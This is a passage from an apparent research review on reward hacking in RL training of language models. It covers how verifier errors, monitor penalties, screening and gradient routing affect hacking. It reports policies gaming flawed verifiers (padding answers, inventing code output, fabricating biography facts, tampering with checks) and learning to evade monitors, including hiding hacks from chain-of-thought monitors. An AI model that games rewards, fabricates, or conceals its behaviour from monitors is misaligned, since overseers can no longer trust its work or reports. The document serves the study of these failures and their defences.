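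$$\frac{(1-a)f}{a + (1-a)f}.$$

| False-positive rate | Final hacks, 30% correct at the start | Final hacks, 5% correct at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 79% |
| 10% | 19% | 66% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% |
| 2.5% | 6% | 32% |

When the policy starts with 30% correct answers, halving the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% removes almost half of the hacks, so protection is nearly proportional. When the policy starts with 5% correct answers, the same improvement removes about a quarter of the hacks. A verifier therefore has to be much more accurate on hard tasks to give the same protection.

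Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that the ratio stays exactly fixed under any update that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor depending only on its reward. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work quite like this. Moya and colleagues considered a policy with one adjustable parameter for each of the three kinds of answer. The logarithm of $h/c$ then changes at the rate

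$$(1 - c - h)(h - c),$$

so whichever of the two is more common gains on the other. If 5% of answers start correct, a 10% false-positive rate means that hacks start at 9.5% and pull ahead. At a 5% rate they start at 4.75% and fall behind. Here a modest improvement in the verifier reverses the direction of training.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

The idealized verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time. If its errors were random, a wrong answer that passed once would usually fail the next time, so the policy couldn't reliably earn reward by repeating it.

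Rad and colleagues showed that the outcome in this case depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. If $J$ is positive, correct answers earn more on average and wrong ones die out. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$, so in this model the policy ends up where a perfect verifier would have taken it, only later. When the researchers added noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

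Training can tolerate a lot of such noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on short programming problems with unit tests. For each prompt, they reversed every test result for all answers with a set probability. Late in training, the average score on the real tests was within 1 percentage point of the score without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

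Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$. At $p = 0.2$, the average learning signal keeps its direction but is 60% as strong as it would be without noise.

### Wrong rejections and extra computation

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more training computation can make up for a noisy verifier. They trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. For each answer, they randomly flipped a "correct" verdict to "wrong" or a "wrong" verdict to "correct", with separate probabilities of up to 50%. They also varied the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32.

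For the larger policy, the fitted curve shows accuracy rising by about 3.4 percentage points each time the number of answers per prompt doubles. More answers helped at every noise level but did not close the gap between noisy and clean verifiers. Extra computation can still compensate for noise when the clean run uses little computation. In a further test, the larger policy did better with 64 answers per prompt and 30% noise of both kinds than with 4 answers and no noise.

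Mitsuhashi and colleagues also concluded that false negatives hurt more than false positives. Rad and colleagues' model may explain why. Late in training, when most answers are correct, the few wrong ones stand out if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If it sometimes does, correct answers make up most of the rejections and obscure the wrong ones. In the model, the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$ over training time $t$ without false negatives, but only as $1/t$ with them.

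The experimental evidence for this difference is weak, because each setting was run only once and the fitted curves don't clearly support it. On the curve for the smaller policy, a 50% false-positive rate alone lowers final accuracy by 14 points, while a 50% false-negative rate alone lowers it by 10. On the curve for the larger policy, moderate errors of either kind improve accuracy, which probably reflects a poor fit. In Plesner and colleagues' set-up, with noise that affects whole groups, swapping the two error rates doesn't change the learning signal.

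These experiments also provide little evidence about hacking. Random false positives don't reward any particular behaviour, so the policy can't learn to produce more of them.

### Systematic errors can do lasting damage

A language-model judge's mistakes are usually systematic. If it accepts a stray bracket as an answer once, it will probably do so again. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect verifier, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%.

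| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

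Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, accuracy eventually improved. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector.

The two keywords had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary reasoning, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. A trick that the verifier accepts is most harmful when a policy can't use it and still do the task.

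Removing errors can make a verifier worse. In one comparison, the researchers changed the verifier that accepts near misses so that it rejected those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier's mistakes were a strict subset of the old one's, but the policies trained with it were less accurate, especially the OLMo model. Near misses on both sides roughly cancel out, whereas accepting them on only one side pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate every time.

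### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied flaws that are more like those of real verifiers than planted keywords are. In their task, a model has to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision and compute the true reward exactly. The true reward is high when an explanation names those features and few others.

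Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731 on unseen rules. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
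|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
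| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge (Claude Haiku) | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The seventh flaw, an outdated copy of the access rules, did no measurable harm. The copy gave many wrong scores but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO learns from how scores compare within a group. The language-model judge was harmless for a similar reason.

The two verifiers that ignored unnecessary features were optimistic, meaning they scored explanations too highly on average. Policies exploited them by padding, for example by citing eight features when three determined the decision. In one run, the verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough gave the final policy a reward of 0.940, but the true reward was 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every answer soon earned full reward, so the policy learned nothing from 137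 of the 150 steps.

Misreading each feature with 15% probability did about as much damage as the padding exploit. This doesn't contradict Plesner and colleagues, because an explanation has ten features and an error in any of them can change its score, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading. But the noisy verifier scored the trained policy below its true reward, so it did not give the developer false confidence.

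Arunkumar and colleagues found that the loss of true reward was roughly proportional to selection error times the share of steps that carried any learning signal. Per unit of that product, optimistic verifiers caused 2.3 times as much loss as pessimistic ones. When they repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, optimistic verifiers again caused more loss per unit. But the verifier that missed padding reduced true reward by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The audit is therefore better at ranking verifiers than at predicting how much harm they will do.

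### How one accepted mistake spreads to other problems

The idealized case treats each problem separately, but a policy uses the same parameters to answer all problems. Li and colleagues studied the effect of this sharing with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters. It learned 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer without changing the false-positive rate.

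Before training, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, hacks ended at 16% and accuracy at 84% on average, but the share of hacks ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a mistake no longer mattered.

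Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the others too, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. The push is stronger from problems where the policy gives that answer often. In a simplified version of Li and colleagues' analysis, an accepted wrong answer spreads when

$$u > V.$$

Here $u$ is the share of the answer's appearances that are on problems where the verifier accepts it, weighted by how strongly the problems influence one another, and $V$ is the policy's overall pass rate. If $u$ is 40%, the mistake becomes more common when $V$ is 30% and less common when $V$ is 60%. The false-positive rate doesn't appear in the condition.

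The researchers then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier. The verifier accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to each. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed the shared error and 90.9% when they removed the problem-specific ones. This gap of about 8 percentage points grew to 38 at a higher learning rate. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

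This is a very small model with planted errors, and whether hacking ends above or below its starting level also depends on the learning rate. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural errors on a larger scale by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, using either the original three or so tests per task or about a hundred additional ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. About half of the programs they wrongly accepted contained real bugs, and the rest failed the additional tests for other reasons.

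Even so, the policies trained on the original tests did only 0.2 points worse on unseen tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. This is close to the idealized case, where training preserves the ratio of hacks to correct answers. The errors differed from task to task, so the policy had no general trick to learn. By contrast, many exploits that fool language-model judges, such as claiming that an answer has already passed review, work on almost any task.

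### Which loophole the policy finds

The policy can learn only from answers it actually produces, so Lyu and colleagues based their predictions of the first loophole on the policy's habits as well as the judge's errors. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded tricks per step is

$$256 \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the trick and FPR is the judge's acceptance rate for it. They call $\hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$ the trick's exposure.

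The experiments tested seven judges and 14 known tricks with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. In all 12 main runs where hacking took hold, the first trick the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

By this measure, fewer errors do give nearly proportional protection. Hacking took hold after the policy had collected a few hundred rewards for a trick, and the step at which this happened was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. Halving the judge's acceptance rate for the most exposed trick should therefore roughly double the time before that trick takes hold. Suppose a policy uses one trick in 2% of its answers and another in 0.1%, and the judge accepts the first 60% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The policy collects about three rewards per step from the first trick and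 about one every four steps from the second. Getting the judge to reject the second trick would greatly improve its score on a fixed set of tricks but would barely delay hacking.

Exposure at the start doesn't predict the whole run. In several runs, the policy later switched from its first trick to one that the judge accepted more often. When the researchers blocked one trick by rule in four runs, the policy found another each time.

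Hacking occurred only on hard problems. When few answers in a group are correct, a trick that the verifier accepts receives a large advantage. This advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. A verifier's errors therefore matter most on problems where the policy rarely succeeds, as in the idealized case.

The tricks appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original policy, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Policies without this addition did not hack within 300 steps. The experiments show which of the available flaws a policy exploits, but not how it discovers new ones.

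### When reward rises while correctness falls

In the idealized case, hacks limit how accurate the policy becomes but never make it less accurate. Moya and colleagues worked out when training does reduce accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$, which falls exactly when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

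The left side is the correct answers lost to hacks, and the right side is the correct answers gained as the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers and a fifth of those are hacks. If acceptance rises by 2 percentage points and the hacked share rises by 5, the policy gains 1.6 points of correct answers but loses 2.5, so its accuracy falls even though its reward rises.

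The hacked share itself grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the parameter directions that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, because hacks contribute more to each update as they become more common. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more. For instance, training might teach a confident style that is more typical of hacks than of correct answers.

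In a small simulation, the outcome of training depended on the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. At 10%, reward and accuracy both improved. At 30%, accuracy improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. A better verifier could therefore change whether training helps.

### Correcting the training with audits

Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without putting correct answers at risk, because hacks can't be identified from that record. Such corrections include penalties that keep the policy near its starting point.

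Their solution is to audit a random sample of accepted answers, which means finding out whether each one is really correct. Let $g$ be the direction of the ordinary update, which increases acceptance, and $v$ the direction that makes the audited hacks more likely. The correction is

$$-\lambda\left(v - \frac{g \cdot v}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The part in brackets is $v$ without the component that would change the acceptance rate. Since the correction leaves total acceptance alone, any probability that it takes away from hacks goes to correct answers.

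The researchers tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

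A quarter may have been enough because there was one obvious hack, which even a small sample would reveal. If a policy used many rare tricks, a sample could miss most of them. Small samples also make the correction noisy. The guarantee assumes that the audits are accurate and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, using a perfect verifier for some training steps and the flawed one for the rest. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off too low, but repairing the run that had collapsed required using it in every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trick but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

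### What a larger verifier would have to do better

A larger verifier protects best if it rejects the hacks that the policy already produces, especially those that work on many problems and let the policy skip solving them. Its accuracy matters more on hard problems than on easy ones. It also needs to rank honest answers above hacks, even if its scores are too high or too low overall. Reducing random errors mainly speeds up learning.

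Plesner and colleagues provide one direct comparison between judges from the same family. They replaced the unit tests with a Qwen3 model that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy scored 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 when trained with the real tests. It peaked at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and then declined, while the scores the judge assigned rose. It peaked at 0.871 with Qwen3-30B-A3B and hardly declined. Training with the larger judge produced 93% of the improvement achieved with the real tests, and training with the smaller one produced 53%.

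Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct answers, but the smaller one's approvals were right less often, so it probably did worse mainly because it accepted wrong programs. Each judge was used in only one run. The larger judge uses fewer parameters per token, so its advantage came from its total size or its training, not from more computation per token.

Other evidence suggests that using a larger verifier reduces the number of errors more reliably than it removes particular loopholes. False positives rose less during training with Wang's larger Qwen judges, but Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly every trick but accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with fewer total parameters, never accepted the brace.

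## What happens when a monitor's flags change the training?

A monitor runs alongside a task reward that may already reinforce hacks, so its effect depends on what the trainer does with each flag. The trainer can subtract reward from the flagged answer, drop the answer from the batch, or confine what the policy learns from it to parameters that the developer later deletes. These options differ in how much they discourage hacking and in how strongly they favour hacks that the monitor misses.

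### Three responses to a flag

Suppose a policy in Wong and colleagues' coding task writes eight programs for one problem: two correct ones, two hacks, and four that compile but fail. The correct programs and the hacks earn 3.5 points each (3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling), and the failures earn 0.5 each. The monitor flags one of the two hacks. The table shows the GRPO advantage each program would then receive.

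| Response to the flag | Flagged hack | Missed hack | Correct programs | Failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3 points | −0.77 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Screening | 0 | +1.15 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| Gradient routing | +1.14, in removable parameters only | +1.14 | +1.14 | −0.86 |

A penalty reduces a flagged hack's reward to no more than a failed program's, so training makes the hack less likely. Screening excludes flagged hacks from both the group average and the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts gradient routing to handle flagged hacks. The hack keeps its full reward, but what the policy learns from it is stored separately.

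The two hacks differ only in whether the monitor flagged them, so the gap between their advantages measures how strongly training favours evasion. The gap is 2.07 with the penalty, 1.15 with screening and zero with routing. But the penalty also discourages hacking most overall. The two hacks' advantages add up to 0.52 with the penalty, 1.15 with screening and 2.00 without a monitor.

### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

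Penalties are especially risky when the monitor reads the policy's chain of thought. As Wong and colleagues recount, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing the hacks such a monitor detects can fail to stop the hacking and can make it harder to see in the reasoning. The developer then loses the evidence that helps monitors most.

Google reported a case in which this happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon itself.

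During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. A developer who judged the run by the model's language would have seen a large improvement. A larger monitor might find more of the hacks in the solutions, but it could not find evidence that was no longer in the reasoning. Google cites the run to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

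### When a penalty makes hacking unprofitable

Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by training a policy, Qwen3-4B, that answered without a chain of thought, so their monitors saw only its outputs or internal activations. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or the policy's accuracy collapsed.

The standard judge, Qwen3-235B, has almost 60 times as many parameters as the policy. Its instructions described reward hacking in general terms without revealing the loophole. With this judge providing the penalty, most runs still ended in hacking, and the average policy solved only slightly more problems than before training.

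A short calculation shows how good such a monitor has to be. Let $c$ be the share of hacks it catches, $f$ its false-alarm rate, $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed, and $w$ the size of the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for passing the tests. On average, a hack earns $3.5 - 3wc$ and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - 3wf$. Honesty pays better when

$$w(c - f) > 1 - s.$$

Wong and colleagues worked through one case, with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a full penalty ($w = 1$) and a success rate of 35%. A hack then earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt 1.25. In the formula, $c - f$ is 0.8, above the required 0.65. With half the penalty, even a perfect monitor would not be enough, because the left side could not exceed 0.5. This fits the experiments, in which small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. The policies kept hacking despite the occasional penalty,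 without having to evade the monitor.

For a monitor, $c - f$ corresponds to $J$, which determined whether training succeeded in Rad and colleagues' model. Both calculations assume fixed error rates, but real monitors' error rates changed.

The formula also shows why easier problems help: with a higher success rate, the monitor doesn't have to perform as well. Wong and colleagues compared two problem sets, which the untrained policy solved 20% and 49% of the time. Without a monitor, all runs on the harder set ended in hacking, as did 60% on the easier set. Across runs with and without monitors, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking by a few hundred steps.

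### Four judge models

Wong and colleagues then compared four mixture-of-experts judges. They first tested the judges on 1,577 labelled programs, without letting them reason. Parameter counts are in billions.

| Judge | Total parameters | Active parameters | Accuracy | Hacks caught ($c$) | False alarms ($f$) | $c - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
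| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 13 | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.1 | 754 | 40 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.82 |

GLM 5.1 was no better than Qwen3-235B on this test, despite having more than three times as many parameters, but it was clearly better in training. Policies monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems by the end of training, compared with 12.7% for those monitored by Qwen3-235B and roughly 12% for the untrained policy. Policies monitored by GLM 5.1 also hacked less, because it kept more of its accuracy as the policies changed.

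More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy in all these comparisons. Wong and colleagues measured capability by an outside index of general performance. They recommend larger judges on this basis but say that the result needs testing with more models. GLM 5.1 is 1.7 doublings larger than Qwen3-235B in total parameters, so the gain in problems solved is about 4 percentage points per doubling. That figure shouldn't be used as a forecast, because the judges come from four different developers and no two of them differ only in size. Their order by total parameters also differs from their order by active parameters.

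By the end of training, Qwen3-235B judged more accurately when it reasoned before giving a score, but GLM 5.1 judged less accurately when it did so.

Switching to a different judge after training would have recovered little of the lost accuracy. In three runs monitored by Qwen3-235B, its accuracy fell by 43%, and that of the other three judges fell by 30% to 34%, although the policies had never trained against them. The intervals are wide (12% to 48% for GLM 5.1), but most of the loss seems to have carried over to the other judges. If a developer trains with one monitor and saves a better one for the final check, both may therefore miss many of the same hacks.

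### How well accuracy predicted hacking

Wong and colleagues tested whether accuracy matters at all by building artificial monitors, made by reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. More accurate artificial monitors led to less hacking and better programs. The real monitors did worse than this trend implied. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

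The artificial monitor with 70% accuracy has a $c - f$ of only 0.4, well below the 0.64 that Qwen3-235B achieved on the fixed test. But its errors are random, so its error rates stay the same throughout training. The real judge started with better error rates and lost much of its advantage. Policies can learn to evade monitors that look accurate before training, so testing a monitor beforehand gives at best an upper estimate of its protection.

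The monitors also included probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations instead of its text. A probe trained on examples of the particular hack from three earlier runs reached an AUC of 0.983 on the labelled programs, compared with 0.909 for Kimi K2.5, the best of the four judges. The probe has a single hidden layer of 100 units, so knowledge of the hack improved detection more here than hundreds of billions of parameters did.

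This probe suppressed hacking in repeats of the same three runs and in new ones, though the policies in the new runs showed signs of learning to evade it. The test used a somewhat easier set of problems, some of which had supplied the probe's training data. A developer would also need labelled examples of the hack, which are only available after some policy has found it and someone has noticed. A general-purpose judge doesn't need such examples, and its size may matter more for hacks that nobody has anticipated.

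### Penalty against screening

Wong and colleagues varied the monitor's influence over training, which they measured as the average penalty in the first 20 steps divided by the rest of the reward. Runs in which the monitor had more influence were less likely to end in hacking or collapse (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, more influence was also associated with more evasion, though less strongly (0.24 in magnitude).

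The monitor had the most influence when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct program and rose in proportion to the probe's score. In that setting, 40% of runs collapsed into policies that gave almost only incorrect answers. Screening, which gives the monitor the least influence, completely prevented one form of evasion when used with probes, but hacking still occurred in other ways. Screening with language-model judges had no benefit.

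The example with eight programs suggests why screening is the weaker tool. A missed hack still receives a large positive advantage, and the flagged hacks can't offset it because they have been removed. If the monitor flags many answers, screening also leaves few to compare in each group, which makes the updates less stable.

Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe. For any monitor, they recommend a low threshold, which catches more hacks but raises more false alarms. In training, a false alarm takes some reward away from an honest answer, while a missed hack trains the policy to hack.

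### Medical advice and biographies

The other two tasks tested whether these recommendations work outside programming. In the medical task, each patient's question ended with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The policy received 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, or half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. It learned to agree with patients too often, even though correct answers scored higher.

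Wong and colleagues improved both of their monitors, a judge and a probe, by lowering the threshold and using easier problems. They also chose a more capable judge and switched the probe from a penalty to screening. With these changes, agreement with wrong suggestions fell by about 23 percentage points with either monitor, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The original probe had not reduced it.

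In the biography task, the policy wrote a paragraph about a famous person and earned reward for the number of facts, the share that were true, and the quality of the writing. The loophole was that the number of facts counted double. The policy could have learned to add true facts, but it mostly learned to make up false ones.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
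| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The original judge, again Qwen3-235B, flagged 29% of the hacks and 25% of the other answers in a small fixed set of biographies, which is barely better than chance. Using it as a monitor did not reduce hacking. The improved set-up removed the hacking, but the biographies were still less accurate than those of a policy trained without the loophole.

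Wong and colleagues undid the changes one at a time and found that both the lower threshold and the more capable judge were critical. This is their clearest evidence that a better judge can decide the outcome, because the rest of the set-up stayed the same. But the evidence concerns the judge's capability, which they did not separate from its size.

### Learning the hack in parameters that can be removed

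Gradient routing is meant to avoid the choice between a penalty that teaches the model to evade the monitor and screening that does too little. Ward and colleagues' version, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small groups of new neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two adapters together amount to about 0.7% of the model's parameters.

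At each step, the policy generates answers with both adapters switched on, and the task reward scores them without regard to the monitor. Answers without a flag update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the forget adapter. The policy also practises on a separate task with no known hacks, using only the retain adapter, so that this adapter learns to work alone. Let $U$ be the answers without a flag, $M$ the flagged ones, $A$ those from the separate task, and $N$ the total number. If $\ell_i$ is the training loss for answer $i$, the gradients for the retain adapter ($g_R$) and the forget adapter ($g_F$) are

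$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i \in U} \nabla_R\, \ell_i + \sum_{i \in A} \nabla_R\, \ell_i\Big), \qquad g_F = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i \in U} \nabla_F\, \ell_i + 2\sum_{i \in M} \nabla_F\, \ell_i\Big).$$

The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without this factor, the policy would learn flagged hacks more slowly than missed ones, so training would again reward evading the monitor. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

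The main test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model returned both its answer and the program that checked it, so it could tamper with the check. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had given the model a hack rate of 4.7%. The monitor caught every instance of one of the three known kinds of hack and no instances of the other two.

With a penalty, the policy stopped using the kind of hack the monitor could catch and used another kind in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the policy hacked in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter cut the rate to 1.6%, and the policy's solve rate on the puzzles was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When Ward and colleagues let every answer update both adapters and then deleted one, the policy still hacked about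 22% of the time, so deleting half of the new neurons was not enough without the routing.

One likely reason is that the hack the monitor could catch kept earning full reward. Another kind of hack therefore had little advantage over it in GRPO's comparison, so training gave the policy little incentive to explore further. Under a penalty, that other hack would have a larger advantage because it would be one of the few ways to earn full reward.

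In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed hacking, a method without routing did equally well. During training, it gave the policy an instruction that invited hacking, and it removed the instruction afterwards.

### Does routing lower the monitor quality needed?

Ward and colleagues tested this most directly with a model of 135 million parameters on six simple tasks. In each task, the monitor had a blind spot for some forms of hacking. They then made the monitor randomly miss some of the hacks it could detect, reducing its catch rate on those from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. At every catch rate, GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did, and in many cases it reduced hacking substantially even at 10%. However, the policies trained with GRAFT often did worse on the actual task than those trained with a penalty.

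A test on a larger model gave a similar result. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding agents, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks with an explicit instruction to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in about 30% of tasks. Without the instruction, nearly all methods had hack rates below about 5%, so the benefit was unclear. The transcripts were fixed in advance, so the model could not learn from evading a monitor.

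These results suggest that a monitor used for routing can miss most hacks and still be useful. Which hacks it catches matters more than how many. On one of the six tasks, Ward and colleagues swapped which forms of hacking the monitor could detect and which it could not, and the policy trained with GRAFT then hacked about 60% of the time. On two other tasks, the same swap did little harm because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. A monitor needs to detect the hacks that the policy already tends to use, as with the tricks in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

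False alarms may be a stricter limit. In the tests on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the monitor was designed to flag only hacks. If it flagged an honest answer, that answer would train only the forget adapter, which the developer later deletes, so the policy would lose what it learned from the answer. When hacks are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low.

GRAFT can also fail with an accurate monitor. Since flagged hacks keep their reward, the policy may end up producing only hacks, leaving no correct answers to learn from. This happened in a harder version of a sorting task, where a penalty worked slightly better. Skills learned from honest answers can also end up partly in the forget adapter, and that part is lost when the adapter is removed.

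The biggest gap in the evidence on verifier size is that the monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, not language models. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and the largest policy they trained by reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters. If the results hold for language-model monitors, routing would reduce the value of a larger monitor that only catches more instances of a familiar hack. A larger monitor would still be useful if it recognized common hacks that a smaller one always misses, or if it raised fewer false alarms.

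## What does a larger verifier cost, and when does it pay?

A verifier normally grades every answer the policy writes during training, so a developer pays more for a larger verifier on every answer. The developer could instead spend that money on careful checks of a few suspicious answers, regular updates to a small verifier, or more training. To compare these options, we first need to know how much the verifier costs relative to the policy.

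### Counting operations

Researchers usually estimate a language model's computation by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training takes about 6, because it also involves calculating how to change each parameter. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies these figures to reinforcement learning, counting the tokens in both the prompt and the answer. For a policy with $N_p$ parameters and $L$ tokens per sample, generation takes $2N_pL$ operations and training takes $6N_pL$, or $8N_pL$ in total.

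For a policy with 8 billion parameters, a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, generation takes $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations and training takes $7.2 \times 10^{13}$, for a total of $9.6 \times 10^{13}$ per sample.

A verifier only has to run. If it has $N_v$ parameters, reads the same $L$ tokens and writes $r$ tokens of reasoning, it increases the cost by

$$\frac{2N_v(L + r)}{8N_pL} = \frac{N_v}{4N_p}\left(1 + \frac{r}{L}\right).$$

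An answer-only judge as large as the policy therefore adds 25%. The table applies the formula to the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge | Reasoning tokens | Operations per sample | Increase in cost |
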